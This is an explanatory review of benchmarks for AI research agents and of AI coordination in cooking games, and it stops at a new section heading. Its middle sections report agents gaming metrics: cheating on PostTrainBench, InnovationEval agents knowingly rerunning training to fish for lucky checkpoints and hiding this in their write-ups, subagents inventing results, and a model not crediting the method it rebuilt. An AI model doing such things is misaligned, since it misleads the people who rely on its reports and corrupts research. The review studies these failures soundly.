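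Lee and colleagues tested the consistency of model judges by having each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual conditions. When a paper must meet every condition, one changed answer can change the overall grade. The reported results therefore use a majority of the four gradings and count a tie as a failure.

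### Grading how the agent worked

MLR-Bench and Into the Unknown grade what the agent submits, including code and logs that can expose a false claim. ResearchFlow-Eval scores the work at each stage as well as the paper. Open-Endedness Bench, by Shi and colleagues, grades only the process. It checks whether the agent drew its conclusions from experiments it really ran, without using the final score or a reference answer.

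Their software turns the agent's log into a graph that links each statement, such as a prediction, to the actions that tested it. A statement earns no credit until an action returns evidence about it. Most scores are the share of opportunities the agent used:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{opportunities taken}}{\text{opportunities available}}$$

In one run, 33 of the agent's 59 checks changed whether a stated claim stood, and the agent read and judged the results of 30 of its 62 experiments without later withdrawing them. The agent's score for experiments is the average of these two fractions, 0.52. The benchmark scores evidence, revision and reward hacking separately and doesn't combine them into a total.

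Shi and colleagues applied this to 119 existing runs on PostTrainBench, a chip-design benchmark and the NanoGPT speedrun. When an agent said that a speedrun experiment had improved on earlier results, the experiment had beaten the run's best result only 16% of the time. On chip design the figure was 29%, about the same as for experiments on which the agent gave no verdict. On the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. A final score wouldn't reveal these mistakes, because an agent can waste most of its experiments and still end up with a good program.

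PostTrainBench's auditors had found cheating in 11 runs, and the software flagged ten of them. It missed the other because the script that prepared the training data wasn't in the log. The software flagged 23 runs in all, and the 13 that the auditors hadn't identified aren't necessarily false alarms, because the auditors had looked only for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models. Shi and colleagues also count other offenses, such as rerunning a recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best result.

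The scores were fairly stable. Grading the same log again changed a score by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and using another judge model changed it by 0.08. But a low score can result from an incomplete log rather than poor research. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 for experiments on PostTrainBench because its logs left out its reasoning, so the software couldn't determine what many of its experiments were meant to test. A good process score also doesn't show that the research question was worth asking.

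### Sending the paper to a conference

Conference reviewers can judge whether a paper is interesting, which rubrics measure poorly, and in a blind review they don't know who or what wrote it. Three papers by AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The same year, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which is more selective than a workshop, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the startup Intology.

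An acceptance like this is hard to interpret without knowing how many other submissions failed, because submitting more papers raises the chance of a success, just as repeated runs do. If each paper has a 30% chance, at least one gets in 66% of the time with three submissions and 97% of the time with ten. The AI Scientist-v2 paper reports all three submissions, including the two that were not accepted. Readers also need to know how many drafts people discarded beforehand and how they chose which to submit.

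Acceptance is also partly luck. In both 2014 and 2021, the paired NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. If each committee accepts 25% of the papers, then each accepts 12.5% that the other rejects, which is half of the papers it accepts. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 37.5% of the papers, so the reviewers did better than chance, but one acceptance is still weak evidence of quality.

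Blind review is a particularly poor test of honesty, since reviewers usually have little time to go through code and logs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, people who mainly read the papers missed fabrication that was visible in the files. The same tests found faked results or unimplemented methods in almost all of AI Scientist-v2's papers, so a system whose paper passes peer review can also produce papers with invented results. The workshop paper may not have had the same faults, since the tested papers came from a single attempt per task with o4-mini.

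### When to trust a model judge

Model judges are most reliable on narrow questions whose answers are in the files, such as whether a number in the paper matches the log. They are much less reliable on novelty or importance. Woo and colleagues cite research which found that model judges agree closely with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. This seriously limits their use in open research, where nobody knows the answer yet. A judge may be able to confirm that an agent ran its plasma simulation as described, but not whether the conclusion is right.

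Model judges make mistakes even on narrow questions. Woo and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best models found fewer than half of the real discrepancies between papers and their code, so a clean report from a judge doesn't prove that a paper is honest. About a quarter of the flags in their own study were wrong, so a person should confirm a flag before a benchmark uses it to disqualify a paper. Programs should check whatever they can directly, including whether a cited paper exists.

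Using several judges helps only if the developer reports their scores separately, because an average can hide opposite rankings. At least one judge should come from a company with no model in the comparison, and the developer should repeat the grading to check whether the verdicts are stable. The judges must still be compared with experts, on good papers as well as bad ones. A developer could collect papers whose results other researchers have reproduced, replace one result with an invented number in half of them, and give the judge all the code and logs. The share of altered papers the judge catches and the share of unaltered ones it rejects would be more informative than its average distance from a human score.

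## Testing agents on questions that researchers have already answered

Evaluators can avoid some of the weaknesses of model judges by choosing a question that people have already answered and hiding the answer from the agent. The agent can use any method, and the evaluators can compare its work with a good human result.

Making sure the agent doesn't already know the answer is hard. The web restrictions that Garikaparthi and colleagues used can't help if the paper was in the model's training data. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also use published papers, and check whether agents do better on the ones their models could have seen. Kirgis and colleagues use papers that aren't public yet. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test based on a recent paper that two of the tested models had never seen.

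### Rediscovering a published finding

FIRE-Bench has 30 main tasks, each taken from a conference paper about how language models behave. A language model breaks the paper into a tree, with the broad research question at the top, narrower questions below it and individual experiments at the bottom. Wang and colleagues pick a central experiment and give the agent the question one level above it. They also tell the agent which data to use and how to measure the results, but it has to design the experiment itself.

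In one task, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long input. According to the original paper, accuracy is highest when the relevant document comes at the start or the end and lowest when it is in the middle.

To score the agent's conclusion, a language model splits it into single claims, does the same with the paper's findings and looks for matches. Precision *P* is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports, and recall *R* is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The final score combines them:

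$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the paper makes four claims and the agent makes five, three of which match three of the paper's, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the F1 score is 0.67. Wang and colleagues compared the automatic scoring with human judgments on a third of the reference cases. It reached an F1 of 0.89, so it is fairly close to what a person would decide.

They ran four agents three times on each task, mostly in August 2025. The table gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

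| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

The same agent could succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two runs scoring 100 and one scoring 0 would produce.

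Agents did best when the question largely determined the experiment, and worst when they had to design a controlled comparison. One paper had tested language models for racial bias in medicine by removing every sign of race from patients' notes, then adding a single racial label and changing nothing else. All four agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race, so they couldn't isolate the label's effect. Two scored zero in all three runs, and none averaged above 34.2. Across the benchmark, Wang and colleagues traced most errors to planning the research or drawing conclusions, and fewer to writing and running code.

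An agent might also lose points for a valid conclusion that isn't in the paper. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that only 4.5% to 10.9% of an agent's unmatched claims were plausible alternatives. Most of the others contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question. However, this check assumes that the paper is right. If a finding holds only for certain models or prompts, a sound experiment that shows this would count as a contradiction.

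The agents might also have remembered some of the answers. With GPT-5, OpenHands scored higher on medium-difficulty papers from before the model's knowledge cutoff than on later ones (44.5 against 23.1), but among hard papers it scored lower on the earlier ones (22.6 against 31.0). Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of contamination, which is fair, though each average covers only five to seven papers. They also argue that an agent that has seen the paper must still write correct code, run it and interpret the output. But the score depends only on the written conclusion, so an agent that remembered the finding could run a poor experiment and still get full credit.

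### Two unpublished papers

Shadow evaluations avoid both problems because an agent can't remember a result that isn't public, and a paper's authors can recognize a good answer that differs from their own. Kirgis and colleagues worked with the researchers who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. These researchers wrote out each paper's main research question without hinting at a solution.

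The Personas paper is about personas, the stable patterns of behavior that language models often show. The agent had to find out whether changes to a model's weights could add, measure and combine personality traits, as if each trait were a direction in space. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new data differs in certain ways from their examples. The agent had to use something specific to this type of model to build a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops but ignores harmless changes in the data.

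Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The agent had $3,000 of credit for model use, additional credit for GPUs, a Linux machine and full web access. It could delegate work to copies of itself (subagents), one of which reviewed its drafts as a conference referee would. It could also send drafts to three outside AI review tools.

The agents originally had five days. Both finished with papers that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject" and a list of experiments they would run with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. They also intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold and to ask for a more readable rewrite. An author of each original paper then graded the result on the NeurIPS form.

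| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except the scaffold bug. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. Training a model on narrowly harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent trained a model only on the style of such answers and didn't see the wider misbehavior, a result its reviewer thought significant.

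### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours analyzing the agents' logs and identified five causes of failure: poor judgment of what makes research publishable, a lack of creative problem solving, a failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and drift from the instructions.

The agents' poor judgment shows most clearly in their choice of evidence. The Personas agent picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and trained models on small sets of text, some of which it wrote itself. It then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this could be circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen,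 the other reviewer, knew from his own research that these signals don't work, so the agent's experimental results were right, but the agent had no basis for ruling out signals it hadn't tried.

The agents also gave up on ideas too early. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods to compare. It tried one, got some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed direction again. Both agents could have started a subagent without the failed attempts in its context, but they rarely did. The task may have made the agents more likely to give up early, because they had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

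When AI reviewers criticized their work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Creative problem solving would have meant redesigning a weak experiment or reframing the question. The reviewers raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made, including that the traits were hand-picked and the negative result was overgeneralized, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. One outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

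Part of the trouble was that the AI reviews listed serious flaws among many small ones, and the agents treated them all alike. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case developers could use AI reviews to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers might reject good papers too. The same doubt applies to the judge in *Into the Unknown*.

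Neither agent used its resources well, although both could check their spending and the time whenever they needed to. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40% of its own. Kirgis and colleagues think that agents underestimate how much they can do in an hour. An agent can reread and edit a whole paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but it learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

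The agents drifted away from even simple rules. They acknowledged the minimum time for exploration early on but later ignored it. Only one used its single paid review. Both papers ran to a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

### What twelve collaborators expected

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the outcome. They knew the scaffold in detail but not the research questions. Eleven of the twelve answered the question about particular events.

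| Prediction | Collaborators who expected it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 | It did, in both runs |
| It gets stuck in a loop of errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 | It didn't |
| It reports results selectively | 7 of 11 | The logs showed no sign of this |
| The paper has obvious formatting errors | 7 of 11 | Both papers were too long |
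| It lies about or misreports an experiment | 4 of 11 | Subagents did, but the main agent caught it |

The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering and about the agents' honesty. Their median estimate of the chance that the agent would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Seven of the twelve said that if the agent failed, the main cause would be weak creativity and judgment, which is close to what Kirgis and colleagues concluded.

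### How much two rejections prove

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent with a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper would fail twice in a row 49% of the time, so the rejections are compatible with the collaborators' median estimate. But neither paper came close to being acceptable, and both contained the same mistakes, so bad luck is a less likely explanation than the count alone suggests. The result also may not extend to incremental research that needs less creativity.

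The reviewers weren't blind, and Africa and Nguyen are also coauthors of the study. The study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To address these concerns, they included collaborators with other views and released the reviews and most of the logs. Many of the criticisms are easy to check, and AI reviewers who saw only the finished paper made similar ones, which is the best answer to the charge of bias. A stronger test would also give the original authors a human-written paper on the same question, without telling them which paper was which.

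That human paper would also show how well a researcher does under the agents' deadline. The original researchers worked for months and used far more GPU time, so a rejection doesn't show that a researcher would have done better in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unspent and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not their number. More time alone probably wouldn't have helped these agents, but we still don't know how a person would have done in the same time.

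The scaffold is harder to rule out. A bug in OpenClaw reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's 5 times, and each reset lost some of the agent's accumulated context. A reader commenting on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argued more generally that budgeting time, keeping long-term goals in view and deciding when work is good enough all depend heavily on the scaffold. Eight of the twelve collaborators thought that a better scaffold might rescue a failed run.

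To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. If the agent stopped early, the software restarted it with a new AI review of its draft. Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. It found a real dataset with a shift in the data, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small, and Kirgis and colleagues found no new contribution in the paper.

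This makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone was responsible. A different scaffold could still help, since Kirgis and colleagues spent less effort tuning the Codex version. After some early trial runs, they had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example. Increasing the model's reasoning did help. In the trial runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5.

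### A new training method in 3,000 GPU-hours

InnovationEval, from the research organization Epoch AI, uses a human discovery whose value a program can measure, so it doesn't need expert review. The discovery is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agent gets a strong existing method as a baseline and, without internet access, has to invent one that scores higher. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times as many as in a PostTrainBench run.

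Owen and Bye report that only one of the two original agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved on the baseline. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method also made training much slower, so it completed fewer steps than SDPO in the same time. When Owen and Bye compared the two at similar training times and left out improvements that came from outside the method itself, Sol achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

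Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what the underlying model can do.

Both agents presented their results as better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually make a useless method look good. The transcripts show that both knew this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

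SDPO is a hard standard to meet. People try many training methods, and Epoch AI picked one that had worked well enough to publish, so most human attempts would also fall short of it. The test also covers only one discovery so far. It is good evidence that these agents couldn't reliably match a successful piece of human research, but weaker evidence of how they compare with an average researcher.

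### Having an idea and carrying it out

By the time Owen and Bye wrote up the results, newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. This made the original test invalid for those models, but they could be used to test whether an agent can carry out the idea when it doesn't have to come up with it.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the method, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of the three models matched the published result.

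Lack of ideas therefore can't be the whole problem. The agents on ResearchGym had similar trouble with methods the evaluators described to them. People also often fail to reproduce a paper from its text, so it would help to know how a team of engineers would do with the same paper and GPUs.

Carrying out an idea requires both engineering and experimental design. The agents in the shadow evaluations had little trouble with engineering, such as getting code to run on a cluster of GPUs. But they failed to design experiments that could distinguish good ideas from bad ones when they rejected hypotheses after small tests. The FIRE-Bench agents also often failed at experimental design when they needed a controlled comparison.

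A small test can easily hide a real improvement. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, and an agent tests the old and new methods, each on its own set of 50 examples. In about a third of such tests, the new method will score no higher than the old one. With 2,000 examples each, this would almost never happen. An agent that drops every idea after one disappointing small test will discard many good ones.

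Fable 5.1's run is the clearest case, because SDPO is known to work. The negative results must have come from the way the agent built or tested it, but the agent took them as a reason to abandon SDPO. In an ordinary research project, nobody would know that the abandoned idea was good, so the failure would look like a lack of ideas.

If agents can do the engineering but people still have to design the experiments, the gain in speed has a limit. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* refers to Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when a fraction *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster:

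$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/k}$$

If agents do half the work a hundred times faster, the whole project goes about twice as fast. If they do 80% of it at that speed, the project goes nearly five times as fast. The size of the effect depends on how much of AI research is engineering, which these tests don't measure. Their results are consistent with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that the company's agents succeed less often on longer tasks.

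### Why only one test found inflated claims

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their logs. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In InnovationEval, by contrast, both original agents inflated their results.

The choice of model can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both tests. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result in the shadow evaluation, but left its reruns out of the write-up in InnovationEval. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that the model has cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, which makes its honest reporting in the shadow evaluation more striking. Each test included only one such run, so some of the contrast may be due to chance.

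A more likely explanation is that the evaluations defined success differently. InnovationEval gave the agents a number to raise and a baseline to beat. Repeating a training run until one scored well by chance would raise that number, while honestly reporting no improvement would count as failure. The shadow evaluations had no such number, and agents could still write a paper about a careful negative result. AI reviewers also criticized the agents constantly and objected to unsupported claims, which gave the agents a reason to add caveats. The agents hedged so heavily that Africa complained about it.

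The two groups may also have counted different things as reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues limit the term to papers that mislead the reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was a similar shortcut. Under that broader definition, the shadow evaluations would show more reward hacking. But the definitions probably explain only part of the difference, because even the narrower one would probably cover InnovationEval's reruns, which the agents used to claim improvements that weren't real.

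Checks during the run probably helped as well. In the shadow evaluations, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five before the final draft. In InnovationEval, people had to find the misleading claims after the runs ended. Owen and Bye say a person would need to check all of an agent's research this way, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

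## Collaborative cooking as a test of coordination

In the shadow evaluations, a main agent assigned work to its subagents and checked the results. Two equal partners have nobody to assign the work, so they must coordinate as they go. Overcooked-AI, the simulated kitchen from 2019, tests this coordination with an otherwise easy task, since the only dish is onion soup.

### One soup, two plans

The kitchen is a small grid of floor cells and counters, with one or more pots, a place to serve, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. At every time step, each cook can move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact" with the tile in front of it. Depending on the tile, interacting takes an onion from a dispenser, drops it into a pot or sets it down on a counter. If both cooks try to enter the same cell, neither moves.

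Suppose that in an invented kitchen every trip takes six steps, whether a cook is bringing an onion to the pot, bringing a dish to the pot or carrying the soup away to serve it. The soup cooks for 20 steps after the third onion goes in. Ana and Ben could divide the work in at least two ways:

| Time step | Separate jobs | Shared onions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ben adds an onion; Ana arrives with a dish and waits | Ana and Ben each add an onion |
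| 12 | Ben adds the second onion | Ben adds the third onion; Ana arrives with a dish |
| 18 | Ben adds the third onion | the soup is cooking |
| 32 | the soup is cooking | the soup is ready |
| 38 | the soup is ready | Ana serves it, and both cooks earn 20 points |
| 44 | Ana serves it, and both cooks earn 20 points | |

Whether to share the onions depends on the kitchen's layout and on the partner. Sharing saves six steps if the cooks stay out of each other's way, but both then reach the pot at the same moment, and in a narrow kitchen they could easily block each other and lose that saving.

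Suppose Ana follows the first plan and Ben the second. Ana stands at the pot with a dish, while Ben adds his two onions and leaves the last one to her. The pot never starts, although either plan would have produced a soup if both had followed it.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, define a convention as a pair of strategies (π₁, π₂) in which each is the best response to the other. Two conventions are incompatible if a cook following one and a cook following the other no longer form such a pair:

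$$(\pi_1, \pi'_2) \notin \Pi^* \quad \text{or} \quad (\pi'_1, \pi_2) \notin \Pi^*$$

where Π* is the set of all conventions. Ana and Ben each chose a sensible strategy, but from incompatible conventions.

Carroll and colleagues drew five layouts that make this kind of agreement hard in different ways:

| Layout | What the cooks have to manage |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | avoiding collisions in a small space |
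| Asymmetric Advantages | giving each cook the jobs that suit that cook's side |
| Coordination Ring | agreeing which way round to walk |
| Forced Coordination | working together when neither can serve a dish alone |
| Counter Circuit | noticing that they can pass onions over the counter |

### Why self-play misleads

The usual way to train a game-playing program is self-play, in which it practices against copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help the program. In a small example by Carroll and colleagues, a program that plans for a perfect opponent would score 3 points against one, and it scores 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, a program that plans for a perfect partner would score 8 points with one, but it scores 1, the worst possible result, when the partner makes a mistake.

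Self-play scores hide this weakness because a copy always follows the same convention. Cross-play reveals it by pairing agents that trained separately. Here are invented scores for two agents, one of which always walks clockwise and the other counterclockwise:

| | with agent A | with agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 40 |
| Agent B | 40 | 200 |

Agents A and B each make ten soups when paired with a copy of themselves, but only two when paired with each other. At 20 points a soup, they score 200 in self-play and 40 together. Both are competent cooks, so the low joint score must come from a clash between their habits. Either agent could be at fault, and either might do well with a third partner. A more flexible agent C might score 160 with its copy and 150 with A or B. It would come last in self-play but would be the best choice for working with an unfamiliar partner.

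### Sixty people and three kinds of partner

To test agents with an approximation of a human partner, Carroll and colleagues recorded people cooking together, about 16 games per layout. They split the recordings in two and trained a model on each half to imitate human play. They used one model as a training partner and kept the other, the "proxy human", only for testing.

Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy human. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the proxy cooked more slowly. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy. It scored well above the self-play agents with the same partner, so slowness couldn't explain the whole drop. Training with a population of different agents didn't solve the problem either. The agent trained with the first human imitation did much better, even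 though it had never trained with the proxy.

They then recruited 60 people online and gave each of them one AI partner for all five layouts. The agent that had practiced with the human imitation scored significantly higher overall than the other two kinds. It did best in three layouts and roughly tied for best in the other two. The advantage was smaller than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even with a person in the way, and people learned to stand somewhere else.

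Other habits were harder to work around. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and would wait there for the person to deliver the soup while they were filling the bottom pot. In Coordination Ring, it kept colliding with anyone who came the other way until that person gave up.

The 2019 results are good evidence that self-play scores overstate how well an agent works with people, but weaker evidence about why human data helps. An imitation of a person makes more random moves than a self-play agent, and practicing with any erratic partner might have prepared the agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents should have brought the same benefit but didn't. However, all the agents in that population had the same network design and trained together, so they may not have varied much.

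### Partners who change their minds

Later researchers mostly tried to widen the range of partners an agent meets in training. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored above the average for people paired with an expert human. The result is promising but not settled, because it comes from a single layout and has a p-value of 0.045.

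Practice partners who use different methods may still not reflect people's different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and is collecting tomatoes for a tomato soup. An agent that has practiced only with partners who score highly by cooking with onions adds onions to the pot and ruins the order.

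Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, blame many failures with new partners on free-riding, in which one agent learns to leave the work to the other. Something like this happened in 2019, when an agent in one position of Asymmetric Advantages let the human imitation do most of the hard work. Qu and colleagues have each agent prepare for a partner who is somewhat worse than the one it trains with:

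$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i, x_{-i}) = \inf_{p}\left[\,U_i(x_i, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, x_{-i})\right]$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the agent's strategy, *x*<sub>−i</sub> is its partner's, and *U*<sub>i</sub> is the average shared reward minus an amount for the agent's own effort. An imaginary adversary replaces the partner's strategy with a worse one, *p*, but incurs a penalty (the KL term) that grows with the difference between the two strategies. A larger τ makes the penalty smaller and the agent more cautious. For a free-rider, the worst change is for the partner to stop working, so a cautious agent does some of the work itself.

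In Qu and colleagues' simplest example, two robots push an object toward a target, and each is penalized for its own effort. Without this caution, each robot supplies a third of the force needed, and the object stops short. Both would be better off if each supplied 40%, which they do at a moderate τ. A much larger τ makes them push too hard. The researchers report that, across several benchmarks, agents trained with their method coordinated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with a standard one, though the caution lowered performance in some games.

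Coordination is also difficult when both partners adapt. Biswas and colleagues use a kitchen with three possible salads, each needing one ingredient from each cook's side. If the person starts on the potato salad and the agent on the lettuce salad, and both switch to the other's choice in the next round, they fail again and could keep failing. The training method avoids this by building up adaptation in levels. Some partners follow fixed rules, a second group learns to adapt to them, and the final agent practices with the second group, whose strategies no longer change. In a study with 25 people, this agent succeeded more often than the alternatives, and participants found it more responsive. It may do less well with people who don't adapt in the way the training assumes.

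Researchers can also help the person adapt to the AI. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) uses a kitchen with the same collision rule and adds on-screen arrows that show where the AI cook will probably go next.

Carroll and colleagues gave each person one kind of agent, so differences in skill between people add noise to the comparison between agents. In *CooT* (2025), each participant cooked with seven agents in each of three layouts. This allows comparisons within one person's games, but people also get better at the game over the 21 rounds.

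### How a language model cooks

The 2019 agents trained at length in a single layout and chose one of the six moves at every time step. A language model has not had that training and may need several seconds for each answer. Most kitchens built for language models therefore let the model choose a larger action, such as chopping an onion at a particular board, while ordinary software handles the walking. The model may receive the state of the kitchen as text, as a picture, or as both.

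Developers also have to choose how many models make the decisions. In CuisineWorld, a text-based kitchen from the MindAgent project (2024), one language model acts as a dispatcher. *DuoCook* reports that this dispatcher sees everything and tells two or more cooks where to go and what to get or put down. No task in CuisineWorld requires one cook to pass anything to another. A dispatcher has to divide the work well, but it doesn't have to predict what a partner will do.

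Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VS-Bench*, measure that guessing separately. They tested 15 models that accept images on ten games, including Overcooked, and gave each model three scores per game. The first is how accurately it recognizes what is in the picture, and the second is how often it predicts another player's next action. The third is its return from playing, rescaled so that random moves score 0 and the best reference player scores 100. These are some of the Overcooked results:

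| Model | Recognition | Prediction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| o3 | 69.8 | 40.5 | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 62.8 | 26.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.9 | 26.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.0 | 27.0 | −0.5 |
| Random choice | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |

Eleven of the 15 models had returns of 2 or less, about as bad as an agent that moves at random. Trouble recognizing the kitchen can't fully explain these low returns, because Qwen recognized it best and still scored below the random agent. Gemini had the highest return even though it predicted the next action correctly only slightly more often than chance.

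When Xu and colleagues replaced the pictures with text descriptions in three of the games, the reasoning models improved only slightly. People given the same observations averaged 62.7 over all ten games, twice o3's 31.4. All of these models are at least a year old, so the gap may be much smaller now.

### One model for both cooks

DuoCook, from October 2026, tests newer models in a more demanding kitchen. Its 20 maps include moving floors, shared equipment, and separate workspaces where the cooks must pass food over a counter. Orders for soups and salads arrive over time and eventually expire. Chopping keeps a cook busy, but soup boils by itself, so a good planner does other work while it cooks.

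A single model controls both cooks. Whenever a cook finishes an action or gets stuck, the software pauses the game and sends the model a labeled overhead picture, the list of orders and that cook's last six decisions. The model names an action and a target cell, and the game resumes. The pause separates planning from speed, but it also means that a slow model isn't penalized for delays that would matter with a human partner who kept moving.

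| Controller | Orders completed | Valid commands | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 84.7% | $5.41 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.8% | 75.6% | $1.09 |
| Fixed script | 21.3% | not graded | none |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.5% | 55.1% | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.8% | 70.6% | $4.61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.5% | 49.7% | $0.33 |

Two models beat the script even though it reads the true location of every station and they do not. On the three maps with separate workspaces, GPT-6 Astra completed 58% of orders and the script completed 8%. But the script gives passing food its lowest priority, and that one bad rule may explain much of the gap. Each model played each map once at low reasoning effort, so more runs could change the ranking and higher effort might raise the scores.

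DuoCook doesn't test whether a model can infer an independent partner's intentions, as its developers acknowledge. The same model controls both cooks, so they share its tendencies. The full instructions also include what the other cook is doing, where it is going and which stations it has claimed. With a shared notebook switched off in both cases, GPT-6 Astra completed 31 of 80 orders with the full instructions and 21 with a shorter version that omitted this information and most of the advice. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the missing advice could explain it as easily as the missing information about the partner.

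A cross-play version would test inference better. Researchers could have a different model control each cook, remove the description of the partner's plans, and compare the results with those of matched pairs.

### When every pair delivers

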